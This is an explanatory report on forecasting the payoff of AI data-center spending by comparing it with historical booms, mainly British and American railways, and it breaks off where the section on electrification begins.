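# Choosing Historical Comparisons to Forecast Returns on AI Infrastructure Spending

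## The AI spending to be forecast, and what a reference class is

AI infrastructure consists of the data centers (large buildings full of computers), specialized chips, and power and cooling equipment used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Spending on it rose sharply in 2024 and has grown steeply since. A few large American technology companies pay for most of it, and they expect to earn the money back by renting out computing power and selling AI products.

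Nobody can yet observe the returns on AI infrastructure spending, because much of the equipment is new and a good deal of it is still under construction. Analysts have therefore looked for precedents, such as the railways of the nineteenth century, electric power, the fiber-optic cable of the late 1990s, the dot-com companies, and the Apollo program. An analyst's forecast for AI tends to match the outcome of whichever precedent he or she picked.

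### How much the companies are spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle do most of the AI spending. Analysts call these very large cloud and data-center companies hyperscalers. The figure to watch is their capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, track, cable or chips. A rack of chips that Amazon buys is capex, while the electricity to run it is an operating cost. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the five companies' combined capex at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, with a projection above $800 billion for 2026. In 2026, capex would for the first time exceed their combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before paying for new assets.

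The latest company guidance fits the projection. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up figures from the October earnings reports of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from roughly $640 billion in their January plans. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. According to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply.

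Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, which makes its spending awkward to add to the others'. It spent $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026, $5.7 billion above its own guidance (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). For the following year, its finance chief forecast a net cash outflow of about $70 billion, according to TMTPost's *甲骨文CFO：预计2027财年资本净支出为700亿美元*. That figure excludes another $20 billion to $25 billion of customer prepayments and timing differences. Oracle spent $28.5 billion in the first quarter alone, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Adding $70 billion to the other four companies' spending gives $790 billion to $810 billion, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's projection.

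The companies have mostly described their 2027 spending plans without giving figures. In October Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected capex to "increase significantly"; Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars from the four is likely. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, had estimated in June that all five would spend $1,090 billion, working company by company from signed contracts, lease commitments and capacity targets. The table below is in billions of dollars. Its 2024, 2025 and 2027 columns are theirs, and its 2026 column is the guidance that Fitzgerald and TMTPost reported.

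| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, latest guidance | 2027, June estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | about 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | about 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | about 70 (year to May 2027) | 105 |
| Total | 226 | 381 | about 790–810 | 1,090 |

The columns are not fully comparable. Wachter and Wachter's total for 2025 is lower than Van Nieuwerburgh's, probably in part because they use fiscal years for Microsoft and Oracle, which ended in June and May 2025. The 2026 column covers the calendar year for Microsoft and the year to May 2027 for Oracle. The table therefore leaves out Microsoft's spending from July to December 2025 and Oracle's $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026, and it somewhat overstates the rise from 2025 to 2026. The companies also define spending differently. Microsoft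 counts finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Meta adds the principal it repays on such leases, while Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle report cash paid out. Sources also differ on Amazon's 2025 spending, which is $132 billion in Wachter and Wachter and $128 billion in D'Innocenzio (2026), *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Despite these differences, spending roughly doubles in 2026 on both Van Nieuwerburgh's figures and the table's.

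Two other mismatches matter more. Some of the capex has little to do with AI. D'Innocenzio notes that Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. The five companies were already spending $155 billion in 2022, on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing as well as some early AI, and Wachter and Wachter treat that sum as the level before the boom. The research group Epoch AI takes a similar approach with American national statistics, extending the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases as a share of GDP to the present and attributing purchases above that trend to AI.

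Hyperscaler capex also leaves out a lot of AI spending. By Wachter and Wachter's count, neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips and often borrow to buy them) and the AI developer xAI together spent about $38 billion in 2025. Hyperscalers that rent from them record the rent as an operating cost, so adding the $38 billion to hyperscaler capex does not double-count it. Meta owns 20% of two data-center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. Its capex does not include the other owners' 80% share.

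Capex is already straining cash. Free cash flow, the operating cash left after capex, came to $62 billion for Fitzgerald's four companies over the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from a year before. In the third quarter alone it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The crossing that Van Nieuwerburgh projected had therefore begun, though the four companies together still covered the past year's spending from their own operations. Investors have noticed the strain, and Chittum writes that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its report, even though Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled. Meta (2026) reported revenue up 26% and costs up 68%.

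### What a gigawatt costs

Engineers size data centers by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. He scales the figure up from a 200-megawatt campus, one-fifth the size. The smaller campus holds about 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips and draws about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 American households.

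The March draft of the same paper breaks down the cost of a 200-megawatt campus. The building costs about $11 million per megawatt, or $2.2 billion. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add about $0.4 billion. The computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, assuming 70% of the campus runs AI training hardware at $40 million per megawatt. The total is $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that the building took a larger share of the cost in older data centers.

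Alphabet's reported spending nearly matches this split. In the third quarter, Alphabet put about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centers, according to Fitzgerald.

At $41 billion a gigawatt, $800 billion would pay for about 20 gigawatts if all of it went into AI campuses, but some of it goes elsewhere. American data centers had a total capacity of about 50 gigawatts in early 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete another 183 gigawatts by 2032. He puts the cost at $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, including early work on projects that finish later, and estimates that this spending would be larger relative to the economy than the railroad, electrification or telecom booms.

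### Returns, useful life and surplus

"Pay off" has at least two meanings, and people who disagree about whether AI spending will pay off often have different ones in mind. The private return is what investors earn from an asset they paid for, such as the rent on a data center campus minus the cost of building and running it. The social return is what the whole economy gains, including gains the owners cannot collect, so an asset can lose money for its investors and still be worth building. If a hospital pays $2 for an hour of computing that saves it $200 of clerical work, the $198 difference is part of the social return but does not go to the campus owner.

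*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that AI investment should be judged by its full social return, and counts against that return the grid capacity, engineers and finance that housing, transport or manufacturing could have used in the same years. In Ireland, data centers used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024. The social return may therefore be higher or lower than the private return.

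Useful life is the number of years an asset can earn money before its owner must replace it. Alphabet assigns about six years to servers and networking equipment and seven to forty years to data centers, so a server it installs in 2026 should earn money until about 2032. Spread over six years, the $5.6 billion of equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs its owner about $930 million a year before electricity, staff or interest. Whether AI chips will earn money for six years is in dispute.

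Utilization is the share of capacity in paid use. If a campus has 1,000 racks and customers rent 700 of them, its utilization is 70%. Overbuild is capacity beyond what customers will pay for at prices that cover its cost. The other 300 racks are overbuild if the owner could fill them only by charging less than they cost. A new campus may be half empty for six months only because customers are still moving in. A full campus is overbuilt if its owner had to cut prices below cost to fill it, and an analyst who looks only at utilization would miss this.

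The financing depends on all of these quantities. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) describes a data center whose lenders count on high utilization for many years. If a new generation of chips arrives, or customers move their work elsewhere, the data center may stop earning money before the owner has repaid the loan.

### Reference classes and the two kinds of forecast

Suppose a friend plans to open a café and wants to know whether she will get her money back. She estimates sales from the number of people who walk past, subtracts rent and wages, and concludes that she will recover her money in two years. This is an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case. Her brother instead looks up the twenty cafés that opened in the neighborhood over the past decade and finds that nine closed before their owners had recovered their money. His is an outside view, a forecast based on the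 outcomes of similar past cases. The twenty cafés are his reference class, and the base rate of failure, the share of the class that failed, is nine in twenty, or 45%.

The brother's method has the advantage that all twenty owners presumably had plans too, so their results already reflect their optimism. Its large weakness is that the forecast depends on which businesses he compares the café with. He could have looked instead at the six businesses that previously rented the same premises, five of which failed, or at the branches of a national coffee chain, 90% of which survive. Each class is defensible, but the base rate of failure ranges from 10% to 83% depending on which one he picks.

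Inside views of AI spending are common, and many are optimistic. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) compares the cost of a single rack of 72 Nvidia chips, including its share of the data center and its yearly running costs, with what customers currently pay to rent such chips on demand. It estimates that the investment pays for itself in around one year, with a wide margin of error. This may well be right for a rack that is running today. But a forecast for equipment that companies will install in 2027 or 2028 needs the rental price in those years, after other companies have installed their racks too.

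Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, offers another forecast. He believes that the company's cloud division can grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years and reach a trillion dollars of annual revenue in five to ten. Amazon (2026) reported that the division was running at $184 billion a year in the third quarter and growing at 39.3%. To reach a trillion, it would have to grow by about 40% a year for five years, or 18% a year for ten. The slower path does not look far-fetched given the division's current revenue and growth. But the forecast is based on what Amazon knows about its own customers, just as the café owner's was based on her count of passers-by.

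Wachter and Wachter use the spending itself as evidence. They assume that the last dollar the companies invest at least breaks even, and calculate that the AI sector's productivity would have to increase roughly 2.7 times for that to be true. Their scenarios, which allow for further jumps in productivity after that, add 5 to 58 percentage points to cumulative American economic growth by 2030. These estimates depend on the break-even assumption, which treats the companies' executives as good judges of their own investments. Forecasters can use a reference class to measure how often people in that position have judged well.

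### One data center, several files

The café's difficulty returns at a much larger scale when an analyst picks the class for AI. Take the 200-megawatt campus again.

Comparing a data center to a railway emphasizes its fixed site, its need for a lot of capital, and the decades that its building and grid connection can last. Railways are usually described as having taken a long time to earn revenue and paid many early shareholders disappointing dividends, while remaining in use generations later. This comparison leads to a forecast of slow returns, perhaps poor for investors but large for society.

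*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* compares the campus with telecom fiber instead. The relevant similarity is that rival firms build at the same time, ahead of demand and often with borrowed money. The paper notes that the fiber turned out to be useful, but the capital structure and the timing were often wrong. An analyst who accepts the comparison should expect a glut, defaults among the weaker builders, and a good business for whoever buys the assets cheaply afterwards.

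If the reference class is moon shots, the forecast does not include revenue. The American government paid for Apollo in order to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union, and the program had no paying customers. Someone who sees AI mainly as a race between nations, or towards a single decisive technology, has some reason to choose this class. The forecast is then about politics, specifically how long the sponsors will keep paying and what they will do once somebody has won.

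The size of the spending does not determine which historical cases belong in the reference class. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft groups AI with railroads, electrification and telecom because in each case a technology with many uses required a large physical network, heavy financing and a bet on uncertain demand. These similarities are real, but the cases had quite different outcomes. The campus as a whole is also hard to match to any one of them. Railway builders put much of their money into land, earthworks and track, whereas two-thirds of the campus is equipment with an accounting life of about six years. One could reasonably compare the building to railways and the chips to something else.

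### Three questions for every case

Because the files conflict, it helps to ask the same questions about each one and keep the answers separate. A verdict such as "the railways paid off" combines at least three different facts.

The payback period is the time it takes for revenue, after running costs, to cover what the assets cost to build. If the $8.2 billion campus earned $2 billion a year after running costs, it would pay back in just over four years. At $1.2 billion a year it would take almost seven, by which time the owner would be due to replace the servers and would have that cost to recover too. A payback period therefore means little unless you compare it with the assets' useful life, since twenty years may be tolerable for a railway embankment but is far too long for a chip.

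The useful evidence of how much capacity was surplus is utilization at its lowest point, how many years demand took to catch up, and how far prices fell in the meantime. The delay matters as much as the size of the surplus, because buried cable can sit unused for three years and lose little of its value, while a server uses up half of its accounting life in that time.

Losses can fall on shareholders, lenders, suppliers or taxpayers, and the consequences differ even when the sums are the same. When a profitable company writes off a bad investment made with its own cash, its shareholders lose money but the company keeps operating. A company that borrowed the money may fail and leave its lenders with losses. The hyperscalers used to pay for most of their data centers themselves. They now also rely on leases, joint ventures, loans from private credit funds, and special-purpose vehicles, which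 are separate companies that exist to own and borrow against one project. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, these arrangements change who carries the risk and make it harder to see, but don't reduce it.

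## Railways in Britain and the United States

Railways are a common precedent for AI spending, but analysts should treat Britain in the 1840s and the United States after the Civil War as separate cases because the two countries paid for their railways differently. British companies sold shares, mostly to individuals. American companies mostly sold bonds, and governments gave some of them land. When traffic was disappointing, British companies generally cut their dividends and kept operating, while many American companies could not pay their interest and courts placed them in receivership.

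### Britain's Railway Mania

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and by the end of 1843 the country had about 2,000 miles of line. The Railway Mania was the burst of promotion and building that followed. Promoters needed an act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, so the mileage that Parliament authorized each year is a fair record of what companies planned, though construction came a year or more later. The figures below come from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), with investment as a share of GDP calculated from his estimates.

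| Year | Miles authorized | Miles open | Investment, £ million | Share of GDP | Revenue per mile, £ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 1,833 |

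From 1844 to 1848 Parliament authorized nearly 9,800 miles of railway, almost five times what was open when the boom began. Companies never built a good part of it. Odlyzko says that about 60% of almost 12,000 miles existed by 1852, but that total only adds up if it includes the 2,000 miles already open. The network grew by about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852, or 54% of the new authorizations.

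Railway companies spent £43.9 million in 1847, which was half of all investment in Britain that year and more than twice what the country spent on its military. Nearly all of the money came from private individuals.

Railway shares peaked long before railway spending did. The best-known index stood at 167.9 in July 1845 and fell, with a few brief rallies, to 60.5 in October 1849. Charlotte Brontë, who had put much of her small savings into the York and North Midland Railway, wrote that year that her £50 shares had once reached £120 and were now at £20.

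Railway dividends peaked almost two years after share prices. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, collected weekly prices and dividends for the lines already running in 1843, which had the best routes in the country. At the start of that year they paid an average of 4.4% on par value, the amount shareholders had put in. The rate rose to 7.3% in July 1847 and fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. An investor who bought in January 1843 and reinvested the dividends had gained about 7% by the end of 1850, while the same money in Britain's other large companies would have gained 57%. An investor who bought at the peak in August 1845 had lost 44%.

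### Paying for shares in instalments

Subscribers to a new railway company paid a 10% deposit, and the company demanded the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, explain that people who received shares directly from the company were liable for all later calls once Parliament had approved the line.

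Suppose a railway's shares cost £50 each, and an investor pays £5 for one and owes the other £45. If the value of a fully paid share rises 20% to £60, his holding is worth about £15, three times what he paid. If it falls 20% to £40, his holding is worth less than nothing, because he still has to pay £45 for something worth £40.

Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that this arrangement enlarged the boom because small deposits let investors take large positions and let many schemes raise money at once. The later calls then pushed prices down. Investors had paid their deposits while the market was rising, but companies called for the remaining 90% over the next several years, as it fell. Investors who lacked the cash had to sell assets, often railway shares.

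Many people at the time blamed the calls for the entire decline and expected prices to recover when construction stopped. Odlyzko thinks this mistake kept investors from looking at the profits of the new lines. The calls can explain why the fall was so long and steady, but they had little to do with the drop in dividends, which were down by more than half by 1850.

Companies also had a good reason to keep building after their investors had lost confidence. Once they had spent most of the money for a line, finishing it for a small return was better than abandoning it for none. In 1850, with share prices still close to their lowest level, companies spent £13.1 million on construction, as much as in 1845.

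### Why the traffic forecasts failed

Promoters hired specialists called traffic takers to estimate how much a new railway would earn. For passengers, the usual rule in the 1830s was to count the people who travelled by coach between the towns at either end of the line and double the number. The rule had two large errors. Passenger numbers typically rose at least fourfold, but most people rode only part of the way and so paid less.

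The errors in the revenue forecasts happened to roughly cancel out. Odlyzko compared the 1836 estimates for six British railway lines with their results in 1843 and found that revenue had reached 80% of the forecast. He reckons that by 1845 it was within 5% to 10%, which is more accurate than most modern forecasts for large transport projects. But construction cost twice the estimate, and investors who had expected 10.3% a year were getting 4.5%.

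Railway directors talked far more about passenger numbers, which had beaten the forecasts, than about revenue. By 1845 almost everyone believed that railway traffic always exceeded expectations. Investors therefore treated the traffic takers' new estimates as cautious, and many hoped for returns far above the roughly 7% a year implied by the official projections for the Mania lines.

Those projections were too high. According to Odlyzko, the new lines cost about 50% more to build than projected, running costs took about 50% of revenue where promoters had expected 40%, and revenue was 30% to 40% lower than projected. Together, these errors would reduce a projected 7% return to between 2.3% and 2.7%. For a line with a planned cost of £100, a 7% profit after running costs of 40% requires revenue of about £11.70. Revenue 30% to 40% lower would be between £7 and £8.20. After half went on running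 costs, £3.50 to £4.10 a year would remain on a line that had actually cost £150.

The East Anglian Railway did about as badly. Its promoters told Parliament that 87 miles would cost £8,786 a mile to build and bring in £1,070 a mile each year. According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), the company had opened 68 miles by the end of 1848 at £18,342 a mile, and its annual revenue was still only £687 a mile in 1855, which is under 4% of the construction cost before operating expenses.

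Odlyzko disputes the claim, common in popular histories, that fraud caused the losses, especially that of George Hudson, the "Railway King", who controlled several lines and stole from their shareholders. Some companies did make their accounts look better than they were, for instance by counting revenue from a half-finished branch while paying no dividend yet on the shares that had financed it. This hid the poor returns for a year or two. But construction costs did not fall after the crash, when auditors and shareholders were far more watchful, so theft was probably not the reason the lines were expensive.

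Railway investors in 1845 also relied on a historical comparison, and it misled them. A railway mania about half the size had taken place in the mid-1830s. Shares then fell, and newspapers printed letters asking whether railways could ever pay, but in the early 1840s the lines began to pay decent dividends. Investors concluded that the panic had been premature. Their reference class contained only this one boom, which had paid for trunk lines between the largest cities. By 1843 those lines already existed, and much of what Parliament authorized afterwards was branches and competing routes.

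There were many critics, but most worried about the wrong thing. *The Times* asked in July 1845 where all the money would come from. Hardly anybody with a large audience asked whether there would be enough passengers and freight, and many critics assumed that the lines would make money once they were finished. Investors did supply the money, so the critics seemed wrong until the lines opened.

### Were the investors naive?

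Campbell and Turner studied who invested in railways using two lists, printed by Parliament, of people who had subscribed to new companies. Women and clergymen supplied 1.2% of the capital, although Victorian satirists mocked widows and clergymen for gambling on railways. Working-class investors supplied about 0.1%, merchants 30.7%, and gentlemen, military officers and the nobility 34.3%. The richest 4% of subscribers provided half of the money. Insiders such as railway directors also invested heavily, and did no better than other experienced investors.

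The evidence has two weaknesses. The second list, which covers the peak of the boom, includes only people who subscribed at least £2,000, so it leaves out small investors. Both lists also leave out people who bought shares from the subscribers, and many of the eventual losers were probably among them. New shares often jumped in price as soon as trading began, and Campbell and Turner note that early subscribers made the largest profits.

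Experienced investors can also be wrong. Campbell considers railway investors in the 1840s short-sighted but consistent. Judged by dividend yields alone, railway shares look overpriced relative to other companies' shares in 80 of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. The overpricing disappears after allowing for how dividends actually changed over the following two years, but it reappears in 41 weeks after allowing for six years of changes. Investors in 1845 were roughly right about dividends in 1847 but badly wrong about those in 1850. Campbell thinks they could hardly have foreseen the potato blight, the financial crisis of 1847 or the extent of the new building.

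Odlyzko thinks British railway investors could have foreseen the overbuilding. By the middle of 1846 anyone could add up the authorized mileage, and that October the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a widely read survey with the numbers needed to see that the industry as a whole would earn little.

Which of them is right depends on the date. When prices peaked in the summer of 1845, Parliament had approved about 3,500 new miles and the record 1846 session was still to come, so Campbell's defence is reasonable for people who bought then. But companies spent £115 million from 1847 to 1850, after the total approved mileage was public. The instalment system may partly explain this, since many shareholders who had stopped believing in their railway still owed it money.

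### American railroads on borrowed money

The American boom was longer and came in waves. The network grew from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to about 184,000 in 1897. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, counts three booms and busts in construction between 1869 and 1896. The first was the most violent. Mileage doubled to 70,000 between 1865 and 1872, and spending peaked at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP.

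Ahamed, a historian and former investment manager who recently published a book on the crisis of 1873, estimates that bonds financed more than three-quarters of American railroad construction, because the country's stock markets were still small. A company can skip a dividend in a bad year and lose only its shareholders' goodwill, but if it skips an interest payment, its lenders can take it to court. A railroad financed with bonds therefore needed steady traffic much sooner than one financed with shares.

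Unlike in Britain, governments also helped the railroads. Between 1850 and 1871 Congress granted them about 130 million acres of public land, typically in alternate one-mile squares along the route. The land was nearly worthless until trains reached it, but a company could borrow against it in the meantime and hope to sell it to settlers afterwards. The grants covered well under a tenth of the mileage the country eventually built, but they mattered greatly to the long western lines, which ran through places with almost no customers. The government also lent bonds to the first transcontinental railroad, at $16,000 to $48,000 a mile depending on the terrain.

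The Northern Pacific, planned from Lake Superior to Puget Sound, received the largest land grant of any railroad but no government loan. Its banker, Jay Cooke, had become famous by selling Union war bonds directly to the public. He promised to raise $100 million for the railroad, but conditions were poor. In the fall of 1872 barely 100 of the country's 350 railroad companies paid dividends, rival lines duplicated one another, and the Franco-Prussian War had reduced European interest in American bonds. The Rothschilds would underwrite American railroad bonds only if they carried a federal guarantee.

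By early 1873 Cooke had raised $14 million, but the railroad had laid less than a third of its planned track. He then began to lend it his own bank's money, which depositors could withdraw at any time. On September 18, 1873 the large New York banks refused to lend him any more, and his bank closed. The stock exchange shut for ten days. Ahamed writes that within two years a third of all American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. EconReporter's *Review of Ahamed's 1873* (2026) reports from the book that railroad stocks fell 50% between 1873 and 1877, and that 1874 to 1876 was the worst three-year stretch of corporate defaults in American history, worse than any in the Great Depression.

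Construction resumed after about five years, and companies added some 70,000 miles in the 1880s. Another wave of failures began in February 1893 with the Philadelphia and Reading, followed later that year by the Erie, the Northern Pacific, the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe. In the middle of 1894 the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, counted 192 companies in receivership, with about 41,000 miles of line, just under a quarter of the network. These figures can't be used to rank the two crises, because Ahamed's third for the 1870s is a share of bonds rather than mileage.

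### How reorganization divided the losses

A railroad in receivership usually kept running. A judge appointed a receiver to manage the line and held off the creditors while they negotiated. The creditors seldom wanted to break up the company, because it was worth far more as a working railroad than in pieces. Committees of bondholders drew up a plan to cut the debt, and the court then sold the railroad at auction, generally to a new company that the committees had set up to buy it.

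A hypothetical railroad owes $20 million on a first mortgage and $30 million on a second, all at 7%. It owes $3.5 million a year in interest but earns only $2 million after running costs. A reorganization plan might give the first-mortgage holders new bonds for the full $20 million at 4%. The second-mortgage holders might get $15 million of 4% bonds and, for the other $15 million, preferred stock, which pays a dividend only when there is money for it. Annual interest would fall to $1.4 million, which the railroad can afford. The old shareholders may keep their shares if they pay an assessment, perhaps $10 a share, which the company spends on repairs.

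Everyone in this example loses something, and those with the most junior claims lose the most. The first-mortgage holders accept a lower interest rate on a claim that is now safe. The second-mortgage holders exchange half of their claim for a risky stake in the railroad's future. Shareholders must put in more money or lose their whole investment. The Santa Fe's 1895 reorganization followed this pattern, charging shareholders $10 a share and cutting the annual interest bill roughly in half.

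The Northern Pacific went into receivership twice. In 1875 its bondholders gave up their bonds for preferred stock. Some of them exchanged the stock for railroad land in Dakota and turned the land into enormous wheat farms. New investors paid to finish the line, which reached the Pacific in 1883, but the company was in receivership again in 1893.

### What the railroads were worth to everyone else

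The best-known attempt to measure the railroads' social return is the economic historian Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Fogel estimated how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move the same farm products by river, canal and wagon, including the cost of holding larger stocks while canals were frozen. The extra cost came to about 2.7% of national income, and he thought the country could have reduced it by digging more canals and improving its roads. Many readers who had believed that railroads were responsible for America's economic growth found the figure shockingly small.

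In 2016, Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck re-examined how much railroads had contributed to the American economy. They used the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties to calculate each county's market access, meaning how cheaply it could trade with all the others. They compared changes in market access with changes in farmland values as the rail network grew from 1870 to 1890. They estimated that removing all railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, and that extra canals or better roads would have made up little of the loss.

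Donaldson and Hornbeck's 60% is a loss of land value, which they convert into about 3.2% of national income a year, moderately above Fogel's 2.7%. Part of the remaining difference arises because Fogel priced the freight that railroads carried, while Donaldson and Hornbeck also capture effects at a distance, such as when a new line lets farmers in another county sell to a city they could not reach before. They disagree more sharply with Fogel's view that canals were a decent substitute for railroads.

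Both estimates cover only agriculture. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later added manufacturing and concluded that national productivity in 1890 would have been about a quarter lower without railroads. Estimates of the social return range from a few percent of income to a very large share of it, depending mostly on how much of the economy researchers allow railroads to affect in their models.

Donaldson and Hornbeck's land values also show who gained from the railroads. Cheaper freight raised the price of farms, and the farmers kept the increase. The land grants were one way to let the companies collect some of it, since their track raised the value of the land they owned beside it. Most lines had no grant and could charge only for freight.

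### Ahamed's case that AI is 1873 again

Ahamed considers the American railroad boom the most instructive parallel to AI, and says it frightens him. He expects the large technology companies and AI developers to spend 2% to 3% of GDP a year, compared with an average of about 2.5% for railroads in the 1870s and 1880s. He puts more weight on how the companies behave and where their money comes from than on the size of the spending. Each company may know that the industry is overinvesting and still keep spending, because the prize for winning looks enormous. The technology companies' own profits once seemed to protect AI from the railroads' fate, but he thinks their growing use of outside money has weakened that protection. He also likens the Franco-Prussian War's effect on capital markets to that of the war in the Middle East, which has raised long-term interest rates and may reduce Gulf investment.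 He compares Cooke's use of depositors' money with the present trouble in private credit funds, which hold hard-to-sell assets bought with money that investors may want back.

Railroad building recovered within a few years of 1873, and he expects AI to be around for decades. In the Keen On podcast episode *Around the World in One Long Depression*, he advised investors to "be optimistic about the boom, but don't buy the stock".

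Some of the damage associated with 1873 had other causes. Edwards (2026), in *The year the bubble burst*, a review of Ahamed's book, points out that industrial production held up in Britain, France and Germany, and that the American recession lasted as long as it did largely because President Grant's administration insisted on returning the dollar to gold. James (2026), in *When Globalization Unravels*, attributes the long fall in prices mainly to steamships, which brought cheap food across the oceans, and gives less weight than Ahamed to monetary mistakes. An analyst can therefore use 1873 as a precedent for defaults on AI investment, but should be careful about using it to forecast a depression.

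The strongest reply is that AI companies, unlike companies in past busts, have so far not built ahead of paying customers. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) makes this point and estimates that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. In 1872, by contrast, more than two-thirds of American railroad companies paid no dividend. As recently as 2025, EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* described income from AI software as quite limited, so the position has changed quickly.

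Current demand for AI infrastructure is a good argument against comparing it with American railways in 1872, but a weaker one against comparing it with British railways in 1845, which also had plenty of customers. Between 1843 and 1846, the ten largest British lines increased their passenger receipts by 41% and their freight receipts by 42% with only 25% more mileage, and dividends were still rising in 1847. The trouble came from lines that had not yet opened. From 1845 to 1850, the industry's revenue doubled, while the capital invested in it nearly tripled.

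Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue has to grow by 64% a year to cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years. British railway revenue grew by about 16% a year after 1845, which was not enough. AI revenue is growing far faster than that, so the comparison does not show whether it will grow enough. But the revenue of existing data centers is the same kind of evidence that reassured investors in 1845.

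### How the two booms answer the three questions

*Payback.* Britain's railways took in about £270 million from 1843 to 1860. If running costs used up half of that, as on the Mania lines, the railways had earned £135 million by 1860, against the £348 million that investors had put in since the beginning. At the 1860 rate of profit, and with no further building, covering the rest would have taken another sixteen years, so payback for the industry as a whole took roughly thirty years from the peak of construction. There is no comparable total for the United States, but in 1897, a generation after Cooke's failure, about 70% of American railroad stock by value paid no dividend.

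*Surplus.* British revenue per mile fell by 27% between 1845 and 1848 (see the table above) and did not pass its 1845 level again until 1856, when the network was three and a half times as long. Demand therefore took about eleven years to catch up with construction. Railway companies could wait that long because embankments last for generations, but an owner of chips with a six-year accounting life cannot. In America the surplus showed up in prices, as the average charge for moving a ton of freight one mile fell from nearly two cents around 1870 to less than one in the 1890s. General deflation and better locomotives explain part of the fall, and competition between parallel lines explains some of the rest.

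*Losses.* In Britain, ordinary shareholders took most of the losses. Owners of bonds and preference shares almost always did well, as did people who had sold their lines to larger companies during the boom, and the railways kept operating. The building strained the banking system, and in the panic of 1847 the government had to let the Bank of England exceed its legal limit on issuing notes, but taxpayers did not have to rescue anyone. In America, lenders shared the losses with shareholders, and Cooke's failure spread them to people who had never bought a railroad bond. The public also bore some of the losses. The federal government eventually recovered most of the money it had lent to the first transcontinental line, but many counties and towns had borrowed to attract a railroad, and after 1873 some of them defaulted on their bonds.

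## Electrification from the 1880s to the 1930s

People who want more patience with AI spending usually cite electrification. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery a year later, but American factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s. In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. The economic historian Paul David used the earlier delay to explain the puzzle in a 1990 essay, "The Dynamo and the Computer". *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, applies his argument to chatbots. If David is right, small economic gains in the first years of AI are normal and are a poor guide to later gains.

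David's argument is about the factories that used electricity. The companies that generated it are a closer match for the owners of data centers. These companies had paying customers from the beginning, so they did not have to wait for the factories. Their investors lost the most in the 1930s, because of debt.

### Why the first motors changed so little

A steam-powered factory usually had one engine. It turned a line shaft, a metal rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts connected the line shaft to shorter shafts, and the shorter shafts to the machines. The whole system turned from morning to night, however few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how electric motors replaced this system in three stages.

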